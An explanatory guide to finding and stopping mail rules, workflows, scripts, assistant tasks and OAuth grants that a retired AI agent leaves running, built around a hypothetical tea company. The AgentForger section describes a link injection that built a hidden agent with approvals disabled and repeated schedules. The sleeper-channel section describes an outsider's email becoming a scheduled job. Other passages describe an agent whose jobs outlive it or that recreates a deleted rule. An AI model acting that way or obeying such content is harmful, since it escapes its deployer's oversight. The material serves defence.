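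In Microsoft's recovery guide, the administrator first disables the account, ends its active sessions, and removes unfamiliar sign-in devices and apps. The last step is to check the forwarding settings and inbox rules. App passwords, which older mail programs use, need separate attention because a password reset does not cancel them.

The order matters because anyone who still has access can put a deleted rule back. *URGENT* (Arguile, 2026), a May 2026 request for help on Microsoft's support forum, describes a personal account in which a rule was deleting incoming mail. The rule reappeared within seconds of each deletion, even after Arguile had changed the password, signed out all sessions and revoked the connected apps. This is one user's report and the cause is unknown, but it is a good reason to check again after deleting a rule.

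Administrators can also restrict where rules send mail. By default, Microsoft 365 blocks automatic forwarding to addresses outside the organisation, and an administrator has to permit exceptions. If the tea company uses Microsoft 365, somebody must have allowed its forwarding rule, so the list of exceptions is another place to look for rules the agent made. An outside automation service that reads each message and sends its contents in a new email may get past the Microsoft 365 block, because the new email looks like ordinary outgoing mail. Gmail asks the owner of the receiving address to confirm before it forwards anything there.

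### What differs when an agent made the rule

A rule created by an agent persists for the same reason as one created by an intruder, and the same commands list it. The steps for removing it are also the same: stopping the agent's access, deleting the rule, then checking that it has not returned. An agent that is still running might notice that the bookkeeper has stopped receiving invoices and recreate the rule.

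Recognising an agent's rule is harder, because investigators look for short meaningless names, missing conditions and folders that nobody reads. The agent's rule might be named "Supplier invoices to bookkeeper" and do exactly that. Microsoft suggests searching for many users whose mail goes to the same destination, but this would miss a single rule in one mailbox. It might also raise a false alarm if an agent had set up the same useful forwarding for a whole department.

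The log may not show who made the rule either. If the agent worked through an employee's sign-in, the entry will probably show that employee's name. A deployer can make the creator easier to identify by giving the agent its own account from the start and having it put a fixed label in the name of every rule it creates.

Deleting all of a user's mailbox rules is sensible after a break-in, but it can do damage after an agent is shut down in the ordinary way. Outlook's start-up command `/cleanrules` does this, and Sikich recommends it for hacked accounts. At the tea company, it would remove the employees' own rules along with the agent's, and the bookkeeper would stop receiving invoices without knowing why. The company might not learn of the mistake until a supplier asked for an overdue payment.

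Keeping the rule has risks too. If the company changes bookkeepers, the old one will keep receiving the company's invoices, including suppliers' bank details and prices. An employee should therefore take responsibility for the rule. An administrator could also replace it with a transport rule that has an end date, so somebody has to decide each year whether to renew it.

### When a message or event starts another automation

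Forwarded mail often goes to a program. Many accounting services give each customer a special email address and create a bill from any invoice that arrives there. Other recipients may have an AI assistant that acts on incoming mail. The forwarding rule then sets off a second automation that belongs to someone else.

The tea company's leftover automation workflow and forwarding rule could combine. The workflow places its Monday order for boxes, and the packaging supplier emails an invoice. The forwarding rule copies the invoice to the bookkeeper, whose software enters it as a bill and schedules the payment. Weeks after switching off the agent, the company has bought boxes, and perhaps paid for them, without anyone there deciding to.

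Deleting the forwarding rule would not stop the boxes from arriving, and the invoices would pile up in a mailbox that the agent used to read. To stop the deliveries, the company has to stop the workflow that places the orders. The company can't see the bookkeeper's software in its own settings, so it would need to ask the bookkeeper what happens to a forwarded invoice.

Calendar events can also start automations. A meeting recorder may join every call on a calendar, and a workflow may run whenever an event begins. Someone other than the calendar's owner may have created the event. Microsoft warns that an emailed invitation can place a malicious link in a calendar even if the recipient never opens the message. Attacks using calendar files nearly quadrupled in June 2026, though from a small base. A program that acts on calendar entries could act on a malicious one just as it would on a real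 meeting.

A recurring event can also stay on guests' calendars after the mailbox that created it is deleted, because each calendar has its own copy. Suppose the tea company's agent had invited the warehouse to a monthly stock review with no end date. If the company deleted the agent's mailbox, the meeting would stay in the warehouse's calendar, and so would anything the warehouse had set to run before it, such as a stock count that it bills to the company. The company should cancel the series while the mailbox still exists, so that the provider sends the warehouse a cancellation.

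## Automation platforms and user-owned cloud scripts

The tea company's packaging reorder runs on an automation platform, which connects a customer's online services so that an event in one can trigger an action in another. Zapier, Make, n8n and Microsoft's Power Automate all work this way. People usually build a workflow by choosing from menus, and an agent that can operate a browser can do the same.

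Each workflow starts with a trigger, either a time or an event. The platform then carries out one or more actions through stored connections, which are permissions to act on accounts at other services. For the reorder, the platform sends the Monday email through its connection to the company's mailbox. Customers can also install n8n on their own servers, in which case a workflow stops when the server stops.

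### Polling and instant triggers

Zapier's *How Zap triggers work* describes two ways a platform can detect an event. With a polling trigger, Zapier regularly requests an app's latest data and runs the workflow if it finds an item whose identifier it hasn't seen before. It checks every 15 minutes on the free plan and as often as every minute on the most expensive plans. With an instant trigger, the app sends Zapier a webhook as soon as it has new data. Most of Zapier's triggers use polling.

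Instant and polling triggers leave different traces for someone searching for leftover workflows. An instant trigger needs a webhook, which may appear in the app's settings, but a polling trigger works without a registered address. The tea company could therefore check every webhook at its online shop and still miss a workflow that reads new orders 96 times a day. The shop's list of connected apps would show only that Zapier has access.

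Zapier ignores data that an app created before someone turned the workflow on, so turning an old workflow back on should not release a backlog like the one Stripe's retries can cause.

### Scripts that run as the person who scheduled them

An agent with access to a Google account can schedule work without an automation platform. Google Apps Script lets users write small programs that run on Google's computers and work with Gmail, spreadsheets and other Google services. A time-driven trigger runs a function in a script at a set time or at regular intervals. The script itself can create these triggers, and Google's *Introducing Script Service* (2012) included an example that scheduled a function to run a year later. Such a trigger would stay inactive for months after its deployer had stopped checking.

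The trigger runs with the authority of whoever created it, even if somebody else wrote the script. If the tea company's agent created a trigger while signed in as the owner, the script would send email as the owner. Many organisations make staff sign in again after a fixed period, such as 12 hours, but Google does not enforce this requirement for Apps Script because triggers run with nobody present to sign in.

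Google does limit how much a script can do:

| Limit | Personal account | Google Workspace (business) account |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers per user in each script | 20 | 20 |
| Length of one run | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Total running time from triggers | 90 minutes a day | 6 hours a day |
| Email recipients | 100 a day | 1,500 a day |

A script's daily allowance covers 15 full-length runs on a personal account or 60 on a business one. These limits only cap the amount of work per day, so a weekly reorder that takes a few seconds could continue for years without reaching them.

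Colleagues who can edit a script cannot see one another's triggers. According to Google's *Class ScriptApp*, the command that lists triggers returns only those the current user created in the current script. HDX, a humanitarian data project, told its staff to create all triggers from one shared account, because otherwise several people could unknowingly schedule the same job.

*Google app script trigger running even after being deleted* (Astorino, 2023) describes a script that kept running every day after its author had deleted the trigger and withdrawn the script's access to the account. The author's execution log showed nothing. A second trigger created by a colleague could explain the runs, but the report does not settle this.

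### When a script's owner leaves

It is unclear what happens to these triggers when an administrator suspends the account that created them. Google's *Suspend a user temporarily* covers files, calendars, notes and YouTube channels, but not Apps Script. In *Apps script projects*, a thread on Google's community forum, a person replying to ChasL believed that suspension would stop the account's scripts. This seems likely, since the triggers run as that user, but a deployer should test it before relying on it.

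Deleting a user's account has clearer effects on the script file. According to Google's *Delete or remove a user from your organization*, files that the user owned disappear after 20 days unless an administrator transfers them or restores the account. Files in a shared drive remain because the organisation owns them. A script there could therefore outlast its author's account, and any triggers other people had created for it could keep running.

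Businesses often want scripts to outlast employees. Berneker (2022) asked in *Ownership of Apps Script Application* whether an app would end if its creator left, and one reply said it would "probably stop working". Another recommended creating all triggers from an account that belongs to a job rather than a person, so that nothing breaks when somebody leaves. If an agent followed this advice, closing the agent's own account would not affect its triggers. However, anyone who could sign in to the shared account could list all the triggers in each script, which most administrators cannot do.

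An administrator can stop a script without signing in as its creator. Google states that shutting down the script's Cloud project, which holds its settings and permissions, stops all runs of the script. The administrator can also turn off Apps Script for the whole organisation, which blocks every trigger, though the change can take up to 24 hours.

Turning off Google Drive instead would be worse. Google's *Turn Apps Script on or off for users* explains that existing scripts would still run, but users could no longer open them.

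### Power Automate flows without an owner

Microsoft calls a workflow a flow, and its *Manage orphaned flows when the owner leaves the organization* defines an orphaned flow as one that no longer has a valid owner. Such a flow may fail if it uses connections tied to the departed person's account. The article gives no date by which the flow must stop.

How long the flow keeps running therefore depends mostly on its connections. A connection can break if its owner's password changes, or if an administrator tightens the sign-in rules or withdraws the permission behind it. Microsoft's *Fix connection failures* adds that refresh tokens, the longer-lived credentials that renew a connection, expire after about 90 days of inactivity. The Monday reorder would use its token every week, so this limit would probably never apply. If a colleague who still works there had authorised the connection, the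 creator's departure might not affect the flow.

Administrators can find orphaned flows by looking for blanks in the owners column of the flow list in Microsoft's admin centre. They can also run a PowerShell script from Microsoft's article to check whether each flow has at least one owner or co-owner who still exists in the organisation's directory. A newer feature lists orphaned flows automatically. Microsoft's plan for the feature, reproduced in azurecurve's *New Functionality in Microsoft Power Automate 2024 Wave 2* (2024), includes each flow's last owner, the number of days since it last ran, and buttons to reassign it or turn it off.

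An organisation could use the PowerShell script to count its orphaned flows, though Microsoft's article gives no figures from anyone who has run it. The count would probably be too low, because the script checks only whether an owner's account exists and would treat an account that an administrator has blocked but not deleted as valid. The script also uses a set of commands that Microsoft has retired and promised to keep working only until March 2025.

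An agent's flows pose a larger problem because they may never become orphaned. If the tea company's agent had built the reorder in Power Automate through the office manager's account, the flow would still have a valid owner after the company retired the agent, though the manager might not know about it. A separate command lists every flow an account created, but it would mix the agent's flows with the manager's.

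A flow may keep using its old permissions after it is transferred to a new owner. Collab365's *Shared Power Automate flows can still die* points out that when a co-owner is added, each action still runs under the connection originally authorised for it. An employee who takes over the reorder could therefore edit the order while the emails still went out through the old connection.

### When platforms switch workflows off

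Power Automate turns off some unused flows. *Auto shut-off of flows* (iTeach MSU, Michigan State University, 2024) gives the limit as 90 days without a run and mentions a warning email that allows 30 days to respond. C# Corner's *Power Automate* adds those 30 days to the first three months, for a total of about 120 days. According to an answer to Rekamanon's question *How can I prevent infrequently run flows from being automatically disabled?* (2020), which cites Microsoft's page of limits, the rule covers free, trial and Microsoft 365 licences, but not licences bought specifically for a flow or a user.

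This rule would not stop the tea company's reorder, which runs every week. It mainly removes flows triggered by rare events. Those flows can still do damage when the event occurs, but the leftover flows that run most often are usually more urgent, and the rule never applies to them.

C# Corner reports that Microsoft also turns off a flow after 14 days of failures if nobody acts, which is a better safeguard. If the company broke the mailbox connection, the reorder flow would fail on two or three Mondays before Microsoft turned it off. The flow would still exist, and somebody could turn it on again.

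On Gumloop, a platform for building AI agents and workflows, a trigger runs under its creator's identity and uses that person's credits and credentials (Gumloop, *What Happens to Existing Triggers When I Change an Agent Collaborator's Role?*). If a colleague changes the creator's role to viewer, the trigger keeps running, but the creator can no longer pause or delete it. If the creator loses permission to view the agent, Gumloop deletes the trigger automatically.

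Gumloop's rule can stop a useful job on the day an employee leaves, whereas Microsoft keeps the flow and lets an administrator assign it a new owner. Gumloop's approach seems safer for triggers that an agent created from its own account, because the deployer can remove them by removing the account's access, without first finding each one.

### Schedules that agents create

Some platforms now invite agents to create scheduled jobs. Railway, a company that hosts software for developers, released such a feature on 20 November 2026, described in Railway's *Changelog #0317* (2026). It works as follows:

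1. The user connects an agent to Railway and gives it access to the code or data that the job needs.
2. The user describes the work and when to do it, and the agent creates the schedule.
3. At each scheduled time, Railway starts a fresh cloud agent, which runs on Railway's computers.

Railway suggests a job that checks every Monday for updates to the software an app depends on, installs the compatible ones, tests the result and proposes the change to the app's developers. This job is a hosted trigger that starts another agent, which may have no way to detect that the company has retired its predecessor. According to Railway's *Cloud agents*, these agents run signed in as the user, with the user's existing credentials.

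An agent can connect to Railway through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI applications to work with outside tools. Through this connection, Railway offers separate commands to create, change, list, run and delete scheduled jobs. Railway marks the delete commands as destructive so that the user's software asks for confirmation before the agent uses them, but it doesn't mark the commands that create jobs. Unless the software asks about every action, an agent could therefore add a weekly job without approval but would need approval to delete it. This sensibly guards against accidental loss, but it makes leftover jobs more likely.

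Before a shutdown, the deployer can ask the agent to run the command that lists jobs and report what it has scheduled. The user can also pause jobs on a page of Railway's new dashboard, after enabling that dashboard in the account settings. Revoking the first agent's access would prevent it from adding more jobs but would probably not end the existing ones, since Railway starts the cloud agents itself.

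The coding tool Cursor has a similar feature. Cursor's *Automations* explains that a user can create an automation from a session with an agent on their own computer. Cursor then runs cloud agents on a schedule or when something happens in a service such as GitHub or Slack. Assistants made by AI companies also store such tasks.

### Chains of workflows

In a chain, one workflow starts another. The first may call the second directly, for example by sending a webhook to its address. It may also write data that the second monitors, in which case neither workflow's settings need to refer to the other.

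Suppose the tea company's reorder also adds a row to a purchasing spreadsheet, and a second workflow books a courier whenever a new row appears. If the company deletes the reorder, the second workflow keeps its own trigger and its connection to the courier. The next time an employee types a purchase into the spreadsheet by hand, the workflow books a courier to collect boxes that nobody ordered. If the reorder had instead started the second workflow by sending a request to its address, that workflow would stay idle after the deletion unless another program sent a request there.

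A workflow can also trigger itself in a loop, like the one Google warns about for Gmail notifications. Zapier gives the example of a workflow that updates the spreadsheet row it monitors.

In some chains, one flow turns another back on after someone has stopped it. iTeach MSU passes on a suggestion for avoiding Microsoft's 90-day limit by creating a flow that checks whether other flows are off and turns them back on. If someone turned off the reorder but missed this second flow, the reorder would start again, so the company would have to stop the second flow first.

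An Apps Script program can do something similar with only one trigger at a time. Each run creates the trigger for the next run and deletes the old one. The script stops running if somebody deletes the trigger between runs, but if they delete it during a run, the script may create a new one a minute later.

### Pausing, deleting and disconnecting

Pausing a workflow, deleting it and disconnecting an account it uses have different effects on later runs and on a run already in progress.

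A paused workflow keeps its settings, and anyone with access can resume it. Snowflake, a data company whose customers can schedule AI agents, even lets users run an automation by hand while it is paused. A pause may also leave current runs going. However, one user, HMJ_Somerset, reported on Microsoft's forum that when Power Automate turned off a flow after repeated failures, it cancelled all the runs in progress. The flow started about 15 runs each day, and many were waiting for replies from outside companies.

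Deletion is permanent, but it may not stop a run already in progress. Skyvern, which runs agents that operate web browsers, says that deleting a schedule does not affect runs it has already triggered. Railway has separate commands for cancelling a cloud agent's task and deleting a schedule, so a deployer who only deletes the schedule should check whether an agent is still working. Deletion can also destroy evidence. Snowflake erases an automation's run history along with the automation, so a company that wants to know what its agent ordered should save the history first.

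Disconnecting an account, like revoking the mailbox grant, makes later runs fail but leaves the workflow in place. A run in progress may stop partway. If the tea company disconnected the spreadsheet just after the reorder email was sent, the supplier would receive the order but the company would have no record of it, and an employee might order the boxes again.

Apps Script limits each run to six minutes. After deleting a script's triggers, the person who created them can wait six minutes for any run in progress to end, then list the triggers again to see whether the script has made a new one.

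## Scheduled and event-triggered tasks inside AI assistants

The tea company's assistant task replies to customers who have been waiting for an answer. Like the packaging reorder, it is a hosted trigger, but it runs a language model. The reorder sends nearly the same email every Monday, whereas the model writes new replies based on what customers have written since the last run, so nobody can predict them from the task's settings alone.

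### How an assistant runs a stored task

For each task, the company behind the assistant stores a prompt (the written instructions for the model), a trigger, and connections to the apps the task may use. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, describes what happens when the trigger for one of its cloud tasks fires:

1. Anthropic's servers start a new session of the model.
2. The session receives the saved prompt as its assignment.
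3. The model does the work through the connected apps, under the account of the person who owns the task.
4. The session goes into the task's history, where the owner can read what the model did.

Each run starts afresh, so the model relies on the saved prompt and whatever it can look up. The tea company's task may have quoted an old refund policy because the agent had copied the policy into the prompt. Every later run would then use that copy until somebody edited it.

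Anthropic treats the prompt only as proof that an authorised session on the account stored it earlier. If the prompt included the words "the owner approves all refunds", they would not count as approval during a run.

Ending the contract for the agent's model may leave such a task running, even if the same company supplies the model and the assistant that runs the task. According to Anthropic's *Trigger a routine through the API*, these tasks use a Claude app subscription, which Anthropic bills separately from the API that developers use to build agents. An owner who closed only the API account would still have an active subscription and the task.

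### ChatGPT

ChatGPT users can create a task on the Scheduled page or by asking for one in a conversation. As of late November 2026, OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* lists a limit of 3 active tasks on the Free and Go plans, 5 on Plus, 10 on Business and Edu, and 15 on Pro and Enterprise. On paid plans, a task can run as often as once an hour.

Users on most paid plans can also create event-triggered tasks, which start when something happens in Gmail, Slack or GitHub. A Gmail task can respond to every new message or only to those with a certain sender or subject. All of a user's event-triggered tasks combined can run up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day. The daily cap adds no restriction because it is 24 times the hourly one. Neither cap would do much to limit a leftover task at a company that receives a few dozen emails a day.

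Approvals are a stronger limit. A task may need the user's approval before it sends a message or changes data in another app, in which case it pauses until the user approves. The tea company's task can answer customers unattended on ChatGPT only if somebody has let it send email without asking.

ChatGPT can also pause inactive tasks, though OpenAI does not define "inactive". Deleting or archiving the chat in which the user created a task also pauses the task. A paused task stays on the Scheduled page, and anyone signed in to the account can resume it. Recurring tasks need no end date. OpenAI's example of a birthday reminder is set never to end.

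Sharing a task can create copies that the deployer cannot control. A shared link contains a snapshot of the task's title, instructions and schedule. A recipient who accepts it gets a separate task that runs in their own account with their own app connections. Deleting the link stops more people from using it, but existing copies keep running. If the tea company's agent had shared its customer-reply task with two employees and both had accepted, the company would have to find and delete three tasks to stop the replies.

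Enterprise customers can search for leftover tasks through the Compliance API, which lets them retrieve records of their staff's ChatGPT use. These records include scheduled tasks but not shared links or their snapshots. The data export for a personal account leaves out all three, so searching it won't show whether any tasks are still running.

The Scheduled page can also list a task that neither the user nor an agent requested. Connecting a bank account to ChatGPT's finance feature may create a "Weekly finances update", which the user has to pause or delete separately.

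### Claude's cloud tasks

A Claude cloud task can start on a schedule, when something happens in a GitHub project, or when another program sends a request to the task's own web address. One task can combine all three triggers. By default, a new task can use every app the user has connected, so a task that only needs the mailbox may also have access to the company's files unless someone removes that access.

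Most runs do not stop for a person's approval. In the usual mode, a second model allows or blocks actions that would otherwise need approval, and the run waits for the owner only in certain cases, such as after that model repeatedly blocks actions.

To start a task by web request, a program needs a secret token that works only for that task. Anthropic accepts up to 30 requests an hour for each task and 100 for each account. Each accepted request starts a new session, so if a monitoring service sends the same alert twice, two sessions may try to fix the same fault. Anthropic refuses requests while the task is paused. Deleting the token permanently removes this trigger, but the monitoring service will keep sending failed requests until someone changes its settings.

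Anthropic's command-line tool shows "none" as the next run time for a task without a schedule, so someone checking the list for upcoming runs could easily mistake the task for an inactive one. A one-off task runs once, switches itself off and stays in the list as "Completed", although the owner can give it a new date.

Each task belongs to one person's Claude account and is not shared with teammates. Whatever it does in GitHub or Slack appears under that person's name. As with mailbox rules, the record will probably not show whether an agent or the employee created the task.

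Two rules stop tasks whose owner has done nothing about them:

- If the GitHub connection is missing when a run is due, the task skips its runs for up to 72 hours and then turns off. If someone reconnects GitHub within that time, perhaps for an unrelated reason, the task resumes by itself.
- If the owner's subscription is paused, Anthropic puts the tasks on hold. They stay off after the subscription restarts until the owner turns them back on.

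On Team and Enterprise plans, an organisation's owner can turn off cloud tasks for every member with a single switch, which stops existing tasks and prevents new ones. This works even if nobody knows which member has the leftover task, but it also stops everyone's useful tasks. Anthropic does not say whether old tasks restart when the owner turns the feature back on, so somebody should look for them before then.

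### Tasks on one computer, and tasks that belong to a channel

Claude's desktop app can also store tasks on the user's own computer. No outside service holds these tasks, so they are not external triggers, but they appear in the same list as cloud tasks and are easy to confuse with them. They run only while the app is open and the computer is awake.

When the computer wakes, the app checks the past seven days for missed runs and starts one catch-up run for each task that missed any. If someone at the tea company found the agent's old laptop after two months and opened the app, a daily task would run once. That is far less than Stripe's backlog after an outage, but one run is enough to email a customer. Deleting a local task leaves its prompt in a file on the disk, which could help someone work out what the agent had been doing.

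Scheduled tasks in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office work, now run remotely, even when the user's computer is asleep, according to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*. On individual plans, tasks that were running on a user's computer before 6 October still run there. Closing the laptop is therefore a less dependable way to stop tasks than it used to be, since it may stop one task but not another created a few weeks later.

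A third arrangement attaches the task to a group. Claude Tag is a version of Claude that people address in a workplace chat channel, and its tasks are called routines. According to Anthropic's *Set up routines*, a routine uses the channel's app connections, and anyone in the channel can list, edit or disable it by asking Claude. A routine keeps running if its creator leaves the organisation, but stops if the creator is removed from the channel.

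These two rules are hard to reconcile, because an employee who leaves a company normally loses access to its channels. The outcome may depend on whether the chat service treats a closed account as a removal. A deployer who wants a routine to stop should disable it by name.

Users can also give Claude a standing instruction for a channel, such as how to answer new requests. Claude saves it in the channel's memory rather than as a schedule, so it may not appear when a user asks for a list of the channel's routines.

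### Gemini and Microsoft Copilot

Google's assistant, Gemini, has two scheduling features. The newer one is part of Gemini Spark, which carries out longer tasks in Google's cloud. Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* describes schedules that start at a set time, when a matching email arrives in Gmail, or when there is news on a topic the user has chosen. A user can have 50 active schedules, with at most 15 tasks running at once. Schedules pause if the user turns Spark off or loses the required subscription, but a task already in progress will finish.

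Deleting a task's conversation in Spark also deletes its schedules, whereas deleting a chat in ChatGPT only pauses the task. Someone who deletes old conversations could therefore delete a Spark schedule by accident, or wrongly believe they had deleted a ChatGPT task.

Spark works only with personal Google accounts for now. If an employee lets an agent use such an account for company work, the company's administrator cannot control the schedules the agent creates.

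Gemini's older feature, scheduled actions, allowed up to ten active actions and was available to some business accounts when Android Authority's *Gemini now lets you schedule tasks ahead of time* (2025) described it. Anyone looking for leftover automations in Gemini has to check both this feature and the newer one. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* advises against scheduling sensitive work because a user who is offline may be unable to stop an unintended action.

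Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, lets users schedule prompts. Microsoft has begun to call these "scheduled tasks", and users can pause or delete them on a page called Task Hub, according to Microsoft's *Updates to Scheduled Prompts in Copilot Chat*.

Disabling scheduled prompts in Copilot can make leftover prompts harder to stop. If an administrator disables the feature through the policy named in Microsoft's guide, existing prompts keep running until their schedules finish, but users lose the menu for managing them. An administrator should therefore delete unwanted prompts before disabling the feature. Anthropic's switch looks similar but stops existing tasks.

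In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that a different admin policy would control scheduled prompts by the end of the month, and that existing prompts would keep running. The feature could become available again in organisations that had blocked it through the old policy. The guide still describes the old policy, so administrators should test how the new one affects existing prompts.

Administrators can list every scheduled prompt in the organisation with PowerShell scripts from Microsoft's *Inventory for scheduled prompts*. The list gives each prompt's name, creator, status and creation date, but not its text or schedule. An administrator could not tell from the list that a prompt called "Morning summary" emails customers.

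Another script, which deletes all of one user's prompts, calls `Remove-CopilotAction.ps1`, but the instructions have the administrator save that file as `Remove-CopilotActions.ps1`. An administrator who follows the instructions exactly will get an error and delete nothing. Prompts that users scheduled during the feature's public preview run in Power Automate, where an administrator has to look for them separately.

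Microsoft's consumer assistant asks for approval before it sends a message or pays for something. For scheduled tasks, Microsoft's *Using Copilot Tasks* says it may ask during setup so that later runs can go ahead unattended. A user who approves a task during setup may therefore be approving months of emails.

### Comparing who can list and stop a task

| Task | Who can list it | Who can stop it | What pauses or ends it | If its owner leaves |
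|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT task | The user; Enterprise administrators through the Compliance API | The user | Inactivity; deleting or archiving its chat; an end condition, for some tasks | No stated rule |
| Claude cloud task | The user | The user; the organisation's owner, for all members at once | Completing a one-off run; over 72 hours without GitHub; a paused subscription | No stated rule |
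| Claude channel routine | Anyone in the channel | Anyone in the channel | No stated expiry | Continues, but stops if the creator is removed from the channel |
| Gemini Spark schedule | The user | The user | Turning Spark off; losing the subscription | Stays in the person's own account |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot prompt | The user; administrators, by script | The user; administrators, by script | The end of its schedule | No stated rule |

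If a vendor doesn't say what happens to tasks when their owner leaves, deleting the owner's account seems likely to end them, since they run under that account. Suspending the account is less certain to end them. To avoid relying on either, a company can have somebody sign in before the account closes, read each task's prompt and history, and delete the task.

The owner's departure is often irrelevant to the tasks an agent leaves behind. A task that the agent created in the office manager's account would still have a valid owner, as a Power Automate flow would.

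The vendors' limits make a manual search practical. On ChatGPT's Business plan, twelve employees could have at most 120 active tasks, and each could read their own ten in a few minutes. The channel routine is the easiest to find because anyone in the channel can ask for the list, but they can also edit what the routine does.

### AgentForger

An attacker can also create scheduled work in somebody else's account. AgentForger was a flaw in ChatGPT's Workspace Agents, which employees build and schedule inside a company's ChatGPT account. The security company Zenity announced it in *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026).

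When an employee clicked a specially crafted link, ChatGPT treated text in the link as the employee's own instructions and built a new agent. The agent ran under the employee's account and used the apps the employee had already connected. Its approval requests were switched off, so it could read and send email without anyone noticing. The employee did not have to enter a password or confirm anything.

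To keep receiving the attacker's instructions, the agent in Zenity's demonstration had twelve hourly schedules set five minutes apart, according to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*. Together they ran the agent every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and it checked for new instructions each time. Limiting how often one schedule can run does little if an agent can have a dozen schedules.

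Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it four days later by removing the part of the link that carried the instructions. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reported that no abuse had been detected. Zenity sells security products for AI agents, so it benefits from warning about a new class of risk, but OpenAI's quick fix suggests the flaw was serious.

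The fix, which removed part of a link, prevented new agents of this kind but would not by itself delete existing ones. Signing the employee out of ChatGPT might not stop them either, since their schedules run in OpenAI's cloud. Administrators can suspend agents and see every agent's configuration and runs through the Compliance API.

### Sleeper channels

An attacker may not need a software flaw if the agent itself will store harmful content. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) studies agents that run continuously on their owner's computer, read messages from many people and act with the owner's authority. It describes a "sleeper channel", in which the agent stores content from an outsider and that content causes an action later, when the outsider is no longer involved.

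They classify these attacks in two ways. The first is where the content is stored when it takes effect: the current conversation, the agent's long-term memory, a skill (a reusable set of instructions) that the agent wrote, a file, or a scheduled job. The second is how far the action is from the place where the content came in:

- the same channel in the same session
- the same channel in a later session
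- a different channel, such as email instead of group chat
- a message to one of the owner's contacts
- a program outside the agent, such as the computer's scheduler

This gives 25 combinations, five of which cannot occur. Maloyan and Namiot attribute two others to earlier research, including memory poisoning, in which false information stored in one session misleads the agent in another. They give examples of four more and leave the other fourteen aside.

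Their main example combines a scheduled job with a program outside the agent. The owner asks for the job, but one of its details comes from an outsider's email that the agent had summarised in its memory. The computer records the job as the owner's, so a later search would not reveal the outsider's part in it.

In a small test, Maloyan and Namiot gave a model this situation together with the agent software's standard warning about untrusted content. The model created the harmful job in 19 of 20 trials, and in 7 of 10 trials of a two-stage version. The warning alone gave little protection here, but the test covered only one unnamed model in one scenario, so it is weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere.

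The proposed defence has three levels. At the first, the software labels each stored item with its source and asks the model to refuse actions that rest on untrusted ones. The second moves the decision out of the model and into conventional software. Each item has a set of sources, S, and an item made from others inherits all of theirs:

S(new item) = S(item 1) ∪ S(item 2) ∪ … ∪ S(item n)

The symbol ∪ means the sets are combined. If the model summarises an outsider's email and then writes a scheduled job from the summary, the outsider is still one of the job's sources, however much the model has changed the wording. The software allows an action only if every source belongs to T, the set of sources the owner trusts, or if the owner has approved that exact action. An approval works once, expires, and arrives through a separate device that the model cannot write to. If the software cannot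 establish where something came from, it refuses the action.

The third level limits what each skill may attempt. A skill can process untrusted content, change stored data or communicate with the outside world, but it needs explicit approval to do all three.

Maloyan and Namiot prove that the second level allows an action only with trusted sources or a valid approval, provided seven assumptions hold. The most demanding assumption is that every item the agent reads or writes passes through one of ten checkpoints. Their software implements five of these checkpoints around the creation of scheduled jobs and passes its 42 tests, but they have not deployed it or measured how much useful work it would block.

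It could block many actions, because the software counts everything the model has read in a session as a source of its next action. An agent that has opened even one customer's email would need the owner's approval to schedule anything. That inconvenience might have been worthwhile for the tea company, because the owner would have seen the assistant task before it was created.

The check applies only when the agent creates, changes or removes a scheduled job. Once an outside service holds the job, it runs without going through the agent's software again. Removing a job needs approval under the same conditions as creating or changing one, so an agent that had been reading customers' email could not delete its own scheduled jobs until the owner approved each deletion.

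## Permissions granted between online services

Every night, a sales-reporting app copies the tea company's customer records from its online shop platform. The agent connected the two services once, and the copying has run since then without further action by the company or the agent. The automation workflow and the assistant task rely on the same kind of permission, an OAuth grant, to use the company's mailbox.

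### How an OAuth grant works

The reporting app obtains and uses its grant as follows:

1. The app sends the user's browser to the shop platform, which shows a consent page with the app's name and the access it wants. The user clicks "Allow".
2. The platform records the grant and sends the browser back to the app with an authorisation code, a string that works once. The OAuth standard recommends that codes expire within ten minutes.
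3. The app's server exchanges the code for an access token and, usually, a refresh token.
4. The server presents the access token each time it requests data.
5. When the access token expires, the server uses the refresh token to get a new one. Nobody has to be present.
6. The renewals continue until the refresh token expires or somebody revokes the grant.

A service sets a token's lifetime when it creates the token. Curity's *OAuth Revoke Flow* explains that the lifetime can depend on the app and how the user signed in. Access tokens often last about an hour. Refresh tokens last much longer, and some expire only after a long period without use, such as 90 days for Power Automate connections.

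Agents often need refresh tokens too. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a report for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) points out that a long task can outlast the agent's first access token. South also expects agents to generate thousands of permission requests, which people may start approving by reflex. An agent that operates a browser can click "Allow" itself, and the service will record this as the consent of whichever employee is signed in.

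Changing that employee's password may not cut off access. *The OAuth Prompt Is Becoming the New Diplomatic Pouch* (Wes, 2026) describes an FBI warning from September about attackers who send prominent people links to malicious apps. The consent page is genuine, so the attacker never needs the password, and changing it does not remove the grant. Some connections do stop working after a password change, as in Power Automate, but a deployer can't rely on this.

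### Why the grant outlasts the app

The shop platform stores the grant, so the reporting app may still have access after the tea company cancels its subscription to the app. A well-designed app would notify the platform that it no longer needs its tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), an internet standard also called RFC 7009, defines a request for this purpose. The request is meant to prevent grants from staying valid without the user's knowledge after, for example, the user uninstalls an app. But the developer has to build the request into the app, and a developer that goes out of business may never send it.

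Microsoft observes that organisations often create apps for temporary use and rarely remove them or their permissions. Its security software can now list apps that have been inactive for at least 90 days and are connected to Salesforce, a service where companies keep customer records. A similar list for the tea company's shop would not include the reporting app, because it runs every night.

The agent's own grants persist in the same way. Wiping the server destroys the agent's copy of its refresh token, but the email provider still has the grant on record. If a backup of the server contains the token, anyone who restores that backup can use the token.

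The tea company is also unlikely to notice the reporting app on its own network. The app's server requests the records directly from the shop platform's server, so the data never passes through the company's office or the agent's rented machine. The company's firewall could have recorded, at most, the visit to the consent page. Any later evidence is in the logs of the two services, and some services do not give customers easy access to such logs.

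### Listing the grants

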